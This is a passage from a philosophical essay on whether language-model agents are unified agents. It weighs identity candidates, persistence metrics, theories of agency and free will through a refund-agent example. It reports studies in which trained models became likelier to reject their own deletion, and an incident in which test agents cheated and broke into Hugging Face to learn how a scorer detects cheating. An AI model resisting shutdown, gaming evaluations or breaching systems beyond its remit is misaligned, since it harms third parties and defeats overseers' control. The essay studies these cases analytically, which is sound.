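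Suppose the model adopts a generous persona in six runs and approves the refund every time. In the other four runs it adopts a strict persona, approving once and refusing three times. Of the 21 pairs of runs that disagree, 18 are between the two personas (6 × 3). The other three are between runs of the strict persona (1 × 3), so only the generous persona is perfectly consistent.

Treating the persona as the agent explains how a jailbreak can make a conversation continue as if with someone else, which the other candidates leave puzzling. But this explanation can easily become circular. If a refusal is our only evidence that a strict persona was present, we can explain away any inconsistency by inventing another persona. We need separate evidence, such as how the model behaves on other subjects in the same run or measurements of its internal activity.

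The persona view also makes character essential to the agent. A persona is a set of attributes, so a large enough change in them replaces it with a different persona. It can therefore vary less than a person can without becoming a different agent. A human clerk who becomes stricter after a bad week, for example, is still the same clerk.

Shanahan and colleagues doubt that either the model or its characters are agents in the full sense. They hold that the model has no goals of its own and that its characters only play at having them. A chatbot also starts with many possible characters rather than one, and the conversation narrows them down, just as the possible objects are narrowed down when it plays twenty questions. But they concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" when the role-play has real effects, for example through email. The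 refund agent is such a case, since the customer gets real money whether or not a character approved the refund.

### The whole system and its memory

The last candidate is the model together with its scaffold. This system made all ten decisions, so all 21 disagreements count against it, as they did against the weights. But the boundary of the agent is different. The rival shop's agent is now a separate agent even though it uses the same model, and the shop's own agent can remain the same agent when its model is replaced.

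The ten runs started from the same state, so none had access to the others' decisions. In normal use, the scaffold could store the first decision in memory and apply it whenever the customer repeated her request. She would then have a 70% chance of getting ten approvals and a 30% chance of getting ten refusals. Her answers would all agree, although the first would still be a matter of chance. Another customer with an identical complaint might get a different answer, unless the scaffold also applied the first decision to other customers.

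A system like this can keep on Friday a promise it made on Monday, because the promise is in its records. But its boundary is hard to draw. For example, it is unclear whether a human supervisor who has to approve large refunds is part of the agent. And if the shop replaces the model and rewrites the instructions, the approval rate might drop from 70% to 20% overnight, and we would have to say that the same agent had changed its policy. People say this of companies, and some legal proposals would set the boundaries of software agents by rule.

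Beckmann and Butlin think there may be no single, clearly correct answer, because people want to identify the agent for different purposes, such as predicting its behaviour or holding it responsible. But a defender of language model agents has to use the same candidate throughout an argument. She can't choose the single run to show that the agent is consistent and then choose the whole system to show that it can carry out a plan over several weeks, because the whole system also produced the seven approvals and three refusals.

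### Where models draw their own boundaries

In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) studied which of these things language models identify with. They gave models standing instructions that described an identity and asked them to rate how much they would like to switch to various others. One identity equated the model with its weights, and another with its character. As a control, the researchers included a version of the weights identity with added statements that contradicted it. The models rated this incoherent version well below all the others.

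Douglas and colleagues suggest that a coherent identity makes the text easier to predict, because it gives the model a simpler account of where the text comes from. However, the models saw the incoherent identity alongside the coherent one it was based on, which may have made the contradictions stand out. Even if the preference is robust, we can't use it to identify the agent, because the weights identity and the character identity are both coherent and can divide the ten refund decisions differently.

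Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tried to change what models identify with. They trained five openly available models on short questions and answers about what "I" refers to. They made five versions of the training, identifying the model with its weights, its running process, its family of related models, its goal or its preferences. The answers described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but included no wishes or values.

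Before training, the models accepted an identical copy running elsewhere as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After training, the figure was 70% for models that had learned to identify with their weights, 83% for those that identified with their preferences and 0% for those that identified with their running process. Models that identified with their weights also became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights, and models that identified with their running process became 52 points more likely to reject a proposal to end it.

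These were all answers to multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The models had no tools, so the study doesn't show what they would do in a real deployment. But if 1,200 short dialogues can change what a model identifies with, we can't find out which thing is the agent by asking the model. What it identifies with could still affect how it acts. For example, a support agent that identified with its current run might treat a promise made in an earlier run as someone else's.

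### When the parts of an identity are active together

If the agent is the whole system, its records may contain everything that defines it even if no single decision draws on all of it. In their 2026 paper on time and identity, Perrier and Bennett distinguish two ways an identity can be present. They divide it into ingredients, such as a name, a role and a constraint. An ingredient is active at a given step if it is present in the system's current state in a way that can affect what the model does next. If a rule stored in a database has to be in the prompt to have an effect, it is not active until the scaffold puts it there.

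Their example has three steps, with a different ingredient active at each.

| Step | Name | Role | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Not active | Not active |
| 2 | Not active | Active | Not active |
| 3 | Not active | Not active | Active |

Each ingredient occurs in at least one of these three steps, but they are never all active at the same step. Suppose the role is to issue refunds and the constraint is a limit of $100. If we ask the agent about its name, its role and its limit in turn, the scaffold may retrieve the right text each time, and the agent will answer all three questions correctly. But at step 2 its context includes the role and not the limit, so it could easily pay out $200.

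Perrier and Bennett turn this distinction into two scores. They divide the agent's activity into windows, which are stretches of consecutive steps, and calculate

$$P_{\text{weak}} = \frac{\text{windows in which each ingredient is active at some step}}{\text{all windows}}$$

$$P_{\text{strong}} = \frac{\text{windows in which all ingredients are active at the same step}}{\text{all windows}}$$

Weak persistence is the share of windows in which all three ingredients appear, even if at different steps. Strong persistence is the share in which all three are active at the same step. Suppose we examine four windows. In two of them the ingredients appear at different steps, in another all three are active at one step, and in the last the constraint never appears. Weak persistence is then 3/4 and strong persistence is 1/4.

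Strong persistence can never exceed weak persistence. A window counts towards the strong score if all the ingredients are active at the same step, and it then also counts towards the weak score, which only requires each ingredient to be active at some step in the window. The gap can be as large as possible, with weak persistence at 1 and strong persistence at 0. This happens with windows of two or more steps if one ingredient is active only at even-numbered steps and another only at odd-numbered steps, because every window contains both but they are never active together.

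The prompt's limited length can also force strong persistence to zero. If the prompt has room for 1,000 tokens of identity and each of three ingredients needs at least 400, at most two can fit at once. Retrieving more documents can make this worse, because long passages may push part of the identity out of the prompt. Perrier and Bennett recommend scaffolds that keep the identity permanently in place, or that block an action until the required constraints are active.

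Their distinction helps explain the seven approvals and three refusals. If the shop's logs show that the refund policy was missing from the prompt in exactly the three runs that ended in refusal, the scaffold probably caused the refusals. If the policy, the role and everything else were active in all ten runs, the disagreement comes from sampling. In that case the strong persistence score could be perfect even though the decisions split seven to three, so it doesn't measure whether an agent behaves consistently.

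The score also depends on the choice of window. A window counts towards strong persistence if all the ingredients are active together at any step in it, even if that step is the greeting and the limit has dropped out of the prompt by the time the agent pays. Shrinking the window to the step at which the agent pays would solve this, but the weak and strong scores are always equal in a one-step window. To find out whether an agent's constraints guide its actions, developers would have to check the steps at which it acts and check that the model follows the text in its prompt. Perrier and Bennett have not yet measured either score on a real system.

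The framework assumes that someone has already chosen the system as the agent and decided which ingredients make up its identity. It is also unclear why those ingredients must be active together for the system to be one agent. A human clerk who is too busy to remember the refund limit may pay out too much, but she is still the same clerk. Low strong persistence is good evidence that a system will break its own rules. But to show that the system is not one agent, Perrier and Bennett would need to explain why software has to keep its whole identity active when a person does not.

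## What theories of agency require to stay constant

Some kinds of variation are evidence that a system is an agent. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo to iron filings near a magnet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or goes around it. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path to reach it, which the filings cannot do.

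### Different means to the same end

Lee and McShea look for two signs of goal-directedness in biology. Persistence is a system's tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity is its tendency to reach the same end from many starting points.

A support agent might try to refund a customer's card, find that the card has expired and arrange a bank transfer instead. When another customer has lost her order number, the agent might find the order by her address. The logs for these two cases have little in common, but both customers get their money. Someone who measured consistency by comparing sequences of tool calls would give this agent a poor score, even though it did its job well.

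*Agency from a causal perspective* treats adaptation as the most important mark of goal-directed agents, which do things for reasons. In its example, Mr Jones turns on a sprinkler, which affects how green his grass is. If greener grass is his reason, we would expect him to leave the sprinkler off after heavy rain. If he ran it whatever the weather, his behaviour would be more consistent, but we would have less reason to think he was doing it for the grass.

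An agent's behaviour can also vary when no obstacle explains the change. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) say in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that we cannot fully predict what an agent will do, but we can anticipate a range of likely behaviour. If a cat likes pushing things off tables, its owner may move a mug without knowing whether the cat would push it off. But when a tiny change to a valid input makes a language model give a completely faulty answer, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil take this as a sign that language models are not yet agents.

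The seven approvals and three refusals in the refund example do not look like Romeo's detour, because all ten runs started from the same state and a refusal is not another way of paying the customer. A goal explains behaviour only if it rules something out, and if we make the goal vague enough, we can describe any variation as a change of means. For example, if the agent's goal was only to deal with the complaint, both decisions achieve it.

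A system can reach the same end from many starting points without being an agent. A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if nudged. Most theories of agency therefore add requirements about what produces the behaviour, and these determine how much a system can vary and still count as an agent under each theory.

### Interpretationism

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to explain its behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) traces the view to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Interpretationists do not require the system to have any particular internal mechanism.

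On this view, a belief and a desire explain an action together. A customer who walks to a shop may want a refund and believe the shop gives refunds, or she may want to complain and believe the manager is in. The walk alone doesn't tell us which, so we need to see what else she does and find an explanation that fits all of it. If she changed her aims at random every few minutes, no explanation would fit her behaviour for long.

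Davidson argued that an interpreter has to find a person mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, because we can recognise a mistake or an irrational act only against that background. So interpretationism allows some inconsistency, as long as the person remains mostly consistent.

Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" (1991) suggests a way to think about how much is too much. A pattern is real, he argues, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, even if the description contains errors. Suppose our support agent decides 1,000 different requests and approves about half. Listing the decisions takes 1,000 bits, one for each. Alternatively, we can say that the agent wants to refund genuine complaints, and then list the exceptions. If this hypothesis gets a proportion $e$ of the decisions wrong, the exceptions take about $1000 \times H(e)$ bits, where

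$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

If the hypothesis gets 10% of the decisions wrong, listing the exceptions takes 469 bits. At 30% wrong the exceptions take 881 bits, and at 50% they take all 1,000. If stating the hypothesis takes another 200 bits, the total at the 10% error rate is 669 bits, far shorter than the 1,000-bit plain list. At the 30% rate it is 1,081 bits, which is longer than the plain list. Over 10,000 decisions, however, the hypothesis would save space even at the 30% rate (about 9,013 bits instead of 10,000). An erratic agent can therefore have real goals that help us predict its behaviour over many cases but are little help in predicting its next decision.

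Coherence matters as well as predictability. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word is bound to have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a refund to a voucher, a voucher to a replacement, and a replacement to a refund. If it will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers, a trader can get it to swap the refund for the replacement, the replacement for the voucher, and the voucher for the refund. The agent then has the refund it started with but has lost $3, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

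Goldstein presents this as a limit that the design of language models places on their agency. But a system can fall short of ideal rationality and still be coherent enough to interpret. Davidson's standard is that a system be mostly consistent, which allows some exploitable preferences as long as they are exceptions.

### How Goldstein and Levinstein apply it to language models

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have such representations. To have the dispositions, a model must produce outputs stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals, and its plans should also survive changes in the prompt.

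They first consider the objection that a language model can hardly act because it only produces text. They reply that a person who could communicate only in writing could still have beliefs and desires, and that text allows for complex plans. As evidence they use an experiment by Mei and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The earlier of two ChatGPT versions tended to make higher offers after playing the responder. The later version's offers did not change, but it asked for less as the responder after playing the proposer.

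Goldstein and Levinstein take this as a sign that models can adjust their strategy to other players. Alternatively, the record of the earlier game may have shifted the next answer just by being in the prompt, as almost any extra text might. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to reword the earlier game without changing what happened in it. If the model is adjusting its strategy, it should make the same adjustment after the rewording.

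Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, often write down a plan, run tests, and revise the plan if it fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains a bug and wants the tests to pass. When a repair fails and the agent tries another, its behaviour resembles Romeo's when he looks for another way past the wall.

But Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour comes from a mixture of training and instructions with no clear priority between them. The second doesn't apply to every agent, since some scaffolds keep records between sessions. The third is the most serious for an interpretationist, because it suggests there may be no single set of goals to find.

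They call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and offer two possible replies.

One view is that each session produces a different agent. An agent that plays chess today wants to win but has no interest in the poetry that yesterday's agent wrote. This is close to Chalmers's view, and both have trouble accounting for plans that outlast a session.

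The other reply is that the unstable outputs come from a stable goal. The model may always want to please the user, and so may say different things to different users. Its words would then be a poor guide to its beliefs, as a flatterer's are. We could test this by rewording a request without changing what the user wants, which should make no difference to a system that only wants to please. A wish to please also doesn't explain why the model refused three of ten identical requests for a refund.

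Goldstein and Levinstein call the data inconclusive because nobody has measured well enough how stable the models' behaviour is across prompts. They propose studying how strategies in games change when the prompt does. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study in *What Do LLMs Want?*, using games in which one player decides how to divide a sum. Most models favoured equal splits. Prompts that hid the social context reliably led them to keep more for themselves, while giving them a persona had less effect.

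This shows that the models' preferences are malleable, but not that they are unstable in the way that worries an interpretationist. A person who cares about fairness may also keep more when nothing suggests that someone else will lose out. Prompt sensitivity in the strict sense would be more worrying.

### Representationalism

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on the rest of the system. A support agent believes a lamp is broken if one of its internal states represents the lamp as broken and leads it to act accordingly.

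This makes representationalists more tolerant of varied behaviour, at least initially. Suppose a state representing the refund as due is present in all ten runs, but the agent refuses in three of them. The belief may be constant, and something else, such as sampling, may produce the refusals. If the state is missing from those three runs, the belief varies too. The decisions are the same in both cases, so we have to examine the agent's internal states to tell them apart.

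Researchers have done this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a separate program could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that when researchers altered the internal state for one square, the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. So the state carried information and guided behaviour. Later work suggests that the model tracks the board with a collection of local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent method.

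Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for a state to count as something like a belief. The state should tend to be accurate, be consistent with related states, be readable by the same method across topics, and influence what the model says. The second and third conditions require constancy inside the model, so a model could meet them even if its wording varied a great deal.

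Current methods for finding such states do not meet this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann tested programs trained to use a model's internal activity to identify true statements. The programs did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had probably learned to recognise some feature that true statements in the training set happened to share. This is a failure of the measurement, so it leaves open whether the models have stable beliefs.

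Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle the question, because researchers can inspect all of a language model's internal states. But they add that instability is a problem for representationalists too. An internal state that guides behaviour under one wording and has no effect under another can hardly be a belief.

Too little variation can also rule out belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we have a belief only if we can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A support agent that kept calling the lamp intact after seeing a photograph of the broken pieces would be consistent, but it would be a poor candidate for having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's weights being fixed during use need not prevent it from having beliefs, because it still responds to new information in the prompt.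 They suggest that the weights store long-term representations, while the activity that a prompt produces contains the beliefs that change.

### Plans and intentions

Michael Bratman's planning theory adds intentions to beliefs and desires. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people cannot weigh every option at every moment, so they settle on plans and fill in the details later. A customer who intends to return a lamp on Friday can arrange the rest of her week around that plan, but it would be useless to her if she reconsidered it every hour.

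Intentions therefore have to be fairly stable. They also have to be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs, and the agent has to work out suitable means in time. A good planner reconsiders when something important changes, for example when the shop announces that it will be closed on Friday, but not without a reason.

This stability matters even when the original choice was arbitrary. If two couriers could collect the broken lamp equally cheaply and quickly, an agent can reasonably choose either one. But after it has booked the first and told the customer, switching to the second for no reason wastes time and may leave her waiting for the wrong van. So Bratman's theory allows an agent to choose different couriers in different runs, but not to switch repeatedly within one plan.

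A language model agent may carry out a plan by reading it from a file. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares GPT models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. The comparison suggests that an intention need not be stored in the head. A note can serve as an intention if it reliably controls what the agent does next and the agent revises it only for good reasons, so a note that the agent reads on Monday and disregards on Tuesday does not qualify.

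Bratman's theory describes a sophisticated kind of agency. A cat can pursue a mouse without a long-term plan. Someone who accepts his account could therefore say that an erratic language model agent pursues goals but fails as a planner.

### Acting as a whole

Christine Korsgaard's theory has stricter requirements. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, rather than from some force within them. People have conflicting impulses, and they unify themselves by choosing according to principles. On this view, an agent achieves unity by acting, rather than getting it in advance from her body.

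Korsgaard describes a student called Jeremy who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then enters a bookshop to look at a book. Before he finds it, a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer and is in too much pain to study. Each change has an understandable cause, but Jeremy accomplishes nothing he sets out to do.

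A language model agent can go wrong in the same way. If it follows whatever text entered its prompt most recently, each step may be a sensible response to that text, but together the steps accomplish nothing. Korsgaard's example shows why the agent also needs some commitment to continue what it was doing when a distraction arises.

Her theory allows people to change jobs, opinions and even principles. But a principle has to cover similar cases, so an agent can't approve one refund and refuse a similar one unless it can point to a relevant difference. If the agent had a policy of deciding by lot, both decisions would follow from one principle. Without such a policy, the seven approvals and three refusals don't follow from any principle.

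This seems to exclude much of what people do, since they often treat similar cases differently. Korsgaard can reply that people are unified to different degrees and that a badly unified person still acts, though defectively. A defender of language model agents can give the same reply, but would have to show that something in the system works towards unity, for instance by checking new decisions against old ones and correcting inconsistencies.

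### Organisms that maintain themselves

Organisational accounts start from living things rather than reasons. Barandiaran and Almendros use three conditions for agency. The system must produce and maintain itself as distinct from its surroundings, this process must determine what is good or bad for the system, and the system must be the source of its interaction with the environment.

Some theories of agency count a bacterium that swims towards sugar as an agent. Its chemistry continually rebuilds its parts and the membrane around them. Because the bacterium would fall apart without this activity, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. It also regulates its own movement to get more sugar. By contrast, when a nurse moves a hospital patient, the movement is good for him, but he isn't its source.

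On this account, almost everything about an agent can change as long as it maintains itself. The bacterium constantly replaces its molecules and changes direction. Barandiaran and Almendros extend the idea to people, who sustain a network of habits by acting on them. For example, a philosopher writes because she is a philosopher, and writing keeps her one. The habits can develop, but they must keep supporting each other.

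Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. People build and maintain the models, and training imposes standards on them from outside. A model loses nothing when it answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that scaffolds with memory and planning bring the systems closer to being the source of what they do, so these systems partly meet the third condition.

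On this account, consistency would not make a language model an agent. A model that made the same correct support decision a million times would still have no stake in the result. Greater randomness would not by itself disqualify it either. Barandiaran and Almendros mention, as one symptom, that a model can often identify its mistakes when asked but doesn't notice them unprompted. This is weaker evidence than the rest, since they also note that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models.

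*Biological agency* argues that current biology does not support the claim that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms, and that the claim is theoretically unsound. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but doubt that they are agents, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what each one has learned. They want an agent's actions to reflect its individual history, so that two agents of the same kind come to behave differently if they have different experiences.

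### Agents that originate their goals

Another view makes consistency almost irrelevant. A commentator in Social Europe defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals and proposes a simple test: whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. An instrument, however sophisticated, pursues whatever goal people give it.

The commentator applies this to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. At least 30% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to cheat and broke in to learn how a scorer might detect it. The commentator considers this impressive problem-solving in service of an assigned goal, but thinks an agent with its own goals would have questioned the tasks or tried to get free.

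A few agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The commentator dismisses these refusals because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which suggests statistical variation rather than principle. The commentator concedes that people also carry out absurd orders, but argues that a person has to overcome her own judgement or discomfort to do so, while these systems have nothing to overcome.

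The uneven refusals do not establish that last claim. They count against a firm principle, for the same reason the split over refunds does, but a weak aversion to unethical tasks that sometimes outweighed the assigned goal could also have produced them. If the agents had refused in every run, the commentator could still have attributed the refusals to training. The argument therefore depends much more on where the goals came from than on how steadily the agents pursued them.

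Originating a goal is hard to define. People get many of their goals from evolution, parents and employers, and nobody chooses their first desires. The commentator needs an account of origination that includes people who adopt such goals but excludes a model whose goals come from training. It could require that an agent be able to examine its goals and reject some in light of others. That would make consistency a requirement again, because the goals an agent uses to judge the others have to last long enough to make a difference.

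Patrick Butlin, by contrast, holds that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it achieve a goal over several steps, as Millière and Buckner report. Many language model agents arguably can. He thinks having desires requires more, including a coherent set of goals that the system acquires through learning. In *Can artificial agents act?*, Striano also argues, with some qualification, that purposeful behaviour is enough to define agency. On these views, a support agent with a borrowed goal can be an agent, and it matters again whether it pursues that goal steadily.

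### When one mind has several sets of beliefs

Theories that require coherent beliefs seem to rule people out as agents, because people contradict themselves. Philosophers who defend fragmentation reply that a single mind can hold different sets of beliefs for different contexts. Each set, or fragment, is coherent, and the contradictions arise between fragments.

David Lewis reported that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never acted on all three beliefs at once, because different beliefs guided him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker similarly held that a person can be in several separate belief states, each of which guides her in some situations. Andy Egan argued that having separate belief states can be useful, since a mind that sometimes forms false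 beliefs too easily can limit the damage to one of them.

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a mind by listing which information is available for which purpose. Most people get stuck when they try to think of an English word ending in "mt", but immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". The information is available to them only for the second task, so a list of what they know would be misleading if it didn't specify the task.

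Prompt sensitivity looks similar. A support agent might apply the refund policy correctly when a customer mentions it but overlook it when she describes only her broken lamp. Millière and Buckner describe a related case inside language models. Some seem to contain a general mechanism for judging whether a simple argument is valid, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is false. People make the same kind of mistake when they accept bad arguments for conclusions they find believable.

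However, if every new wording could have its own fragment, we could make any system coherent. For an interpretationist, there are too many fragments when a list of them is no shorter than a list of the behaviour. Suppose a shop tries 100 wordings of one refund request, and the agent approves all 60 polite versions and refuses all 40 curt ones. Two fragments and a rule about tone cover these results and let us predict the response to the next wording. If the approvals followed no pattern, we would need 100 separate entries and could not use them to predict the 101st response.

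Even a few fragments can be too many if they never affect each other. Lewis could revise his beliefs about Princeton when he noticed that they conflicted. We can test a support agent for a similar ability by showing it two of its own incompatible decisions. A well-integrated system would explain the difference or correct one of the decisions, and the correction would affect later conversations. In a language model agent, the scaffold usually has to store the correction, so an agent without lasting records might resolve the same conflict repeatedly.

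This also helps us decide whether to treat a system as one agent with several fragments or as several agents. Fragments of one mind share at least some goals and can pass information to each other. If the chess player and the poet in Goldstein and Levinstein's example share no goals and can't pass information to each other, we gain little by calling them parts of one agent.

But fragmentation cannot explain the ten refund decisions. All ten runs had the same prompt, so the context should have activated the same fragment each time. If we suppose that chance selects the fragment, we need evidence of the fragments besides the decisions themselves.

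### The theories compared

A support agent changes its means when it pays by bank transfer because a card has expired, and it changes an incidental attribute when it becomes chattier. Its goals can also change. It might stop trying to settle complaints quickly and start looking for fraud because the shop has discovered a series of false claims. Or it might look for fraud in one run and try to satisfy the customer in the next, even though the facts are the same. The table shows how each theory treats these changes. A system may avoid every change a theory rules out and still fail the theory's other requirements.

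| Theory | Change of means | Change of incidental attributes | Change of goals for a reason | Change of goals for no reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Evidence of a goal when it gets around an obstacle | Allowed | Allowed if the new goals still make sense of the behaviour | Allowed occasionally; if frequent, there are no goals to attribute |
| Representationalism | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if internal states still guide action | Counts against stable desires if the internal states change too |
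| Bratman's planning theory | Expected as the agent fills in its plans | Allowed | Allowed, since good planners reconsider | Undermines planning, but not simpler kinds of agency |
| Korsgaard's self-unification | Allowed under a constant principle | Allowed | Allowed if the reason would apply in similar cases | Makes the action defective or not the agent's own |
| Organisational accounts | Expected when it helps the system maintain itself | Allowed | Allowed if the goals still arise from self-maintenance | Matters if it threatens self-maintenance |
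| Goal origination | Not enough for agency | Irrelevant | Evidence of agency only if the reason is the agent's own | Not evidence of agency |

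## Whether an outcome of chance can be an agent's own choice

The support agent has the same weights and prompt in the seven runs where it approves the refund and the three where it refuses, and a random draw determines which it does. Philosophers have long argued about whether a decision made this way can be the agent's own, because some of them think free human decisions also involve chance.

### The replay argument

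Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if determinism is true. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) hold that people do act freely and that determinism must therefore be false. Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian, writes in *Metaphysics* (2009) that someone has free will if she is at least sometimes able to take more than one of the forks in the road before her. But he admits that he can't explain how this is possible, and his paper "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000) presents the difficulty as a thought experiment.

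Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines her decision, and she tells the truth. The argument then goes as follows:

1. God returns the universe to its state just before her decision and lets it run forward again, many times over.
2. Because nothing determines the decision, Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others.
3. The proportion of truthful replays settles down. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes van Inwagen's figures, which are 53 truths and 48 lies after a hundred replays, and 493 truths and 508 lies after a thousand (both counts include the original decision).
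4. Anyone watching would become convinced that the result of the next replay is a matter of chance.
5. The original decision was no different from the replays, so it was a matter of chance too.
6. If it was a matter of chance whether Alice lied, it was not up to her.

The statistics matter less to this argument than they seem to. Pruss (2022) lists the possible results: the proportion of replays in which Alice tells the truth settles between 0 and 1, every replay comes out the same, or the proportion keeps changing. None of these looks like free choice. If Alice told the truth every time, we would suspect that something determined her decision, and a proportion that never settled would give her no more control than one that did.

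The weak point is the move from step 5 to step 6. "A matter of chance" can mean that nothing determined the decision, which libertarians accept, or that Alice did not control it, which they deny. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo tries to defend the move by arguing that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes. Suppose a device in Alice's head made her tell the truth whenever a certain atom decayed. Nobody would call the result her free choice, so a libertarian has to explain how Alice's actual decision differs.

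### Kane, Mele and the compatibilists

Robert Kane answers that the real Alice is trying to do both things. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to her meeting. Kane holds that she tries to do each, that the conflict between these efforts leaves the outcome undetermined, and that whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do for her own reasons. He compares her to a man who tries to break a glass table by striking it. Even if it was undetermined whether the glass would break, the man can't escape blame by saying that it broke by chance.

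Kane's account explains how either outcome could be her own choice, which the atom device does not allow. It is less clear that people really try to do two incompatible things at once. The account also doesn't explain why she helped instead of going to her meeting, since she made both efforts in every replay.

Alfred Mele concentrates on that missing explanation in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). In his example, Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon, but someone has bribed him to toss it late. Two worlds could be identical until the moment of decision, with Bob tossing the coin on time in one and cheating in the other. Nothing about his character, abilities or prior state of mind explains the difference, so it seems to be luck. Mele doesn't conclude that Bob is unfree, and suggests on the libertarian's behalf that Bob's earlier decisions helped set the odds. If Bob has given in to many small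 temptations, a 60% chance that he cheats today is partly his own doing. A young child has had little influence on her odds and so bears little responsibility.

A support agent in its first conversation has less influence over its odds than the child does, because its developers and the shop set all of them. An agent whose scaffold records past mistakes and feeds the lessons into later prompts would have some influence over its odds.

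Compatibilists think Alice's honesty is her own if it comes from her values and she would have lied given a good enough reason, even if her decision wasn't open in van Inwagen's sense. In a deterministic world she would tell the truth in every replay, but only because she would have the same reasons every time. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

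Some philosophers argue that free will requires determinism, because nobody controls what happens by chance. Others allow some chance. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) require a free action to cohere with the agent's "personality frame", and claim this solves the problem of luck. But if Alice is mostly honest and tells kind lies, both telling the truth and telling a kind lie might fit her personality, so coherence with it can't explain which she chooses. Even philosophers who think determinism rules out free will find it hard to say what indeterminism contributes. It is "far from obvious how indeterminism would help", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*.

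### Three places where chance can enter

Suppose a human clerk is deciding whether to give a refund. Chance may affect which considerations come to mind, such as whether she remembers that this customer had the same trouble last year. Daniel Dennett and Mele have both suggested that libertarians could place the indeterminism at this stage, since the clerk still decides by weighing whatever she remembers. Kane thinks libertarians need more, because once the considerations have come to mind, only one decision may be possible. For a compatibilist, this kind of chance does little harm unless it regularly keeps the clerk from remembering important reasons.

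Chance may also affect the decision itself, so that the clerk could decide either way with exactly the same considerations in mind. The replay argument is aimed at decisions like this. Kane thinks people have free will only if some of their decisions are like this, while compatibilists usually see this as a loss of control, because the clerk's reasons no longer determine what she does. The exception is a tie, such as the earlier choice between two equally good couriers.

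Finally, she may decide to pay $50 but type $500 because her finger slips. Chance then affects the result but not her choice, and hardly anyone would say the slip makes her less of an agent, though constant slips would keep her from getting much done.

A language model agent samples the reasoning it writes before deciding, the word "approve" or "refuse", and the amount in the tool call. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some evidence about when the decision forms. The agents chose among four directions of movement, and the researchers measured the probability of each direction as the written reasoning grew. Before any reasoning, the direction an agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 if all four had been equally likely. The median point of commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

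So the prompt alone usually did not settle the move, and sampling could have influenced it. But the reasoning might have led to the same move whatever was sampled. To find out, researchers would have to restart the reasoning from the same point many times and see how often the move changed.

It also matters whether the support agent writes its reasons before or after its decision. If it writes them first, chance can affect which considerations it takes into account. If it writes "refuse" first and then explains that the claim looked suspicious, the suspicion may have played no part in the refusal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point with a guessing game much like twenty questions. If a model names 7 as its secret number without having chosen it beforehand, any reason it then gives for picking 7 may be invented afterwards. The paper adds that always taking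 the top-scoring token is not a choice by the model either, since it only applies a fixed rule to the scores.

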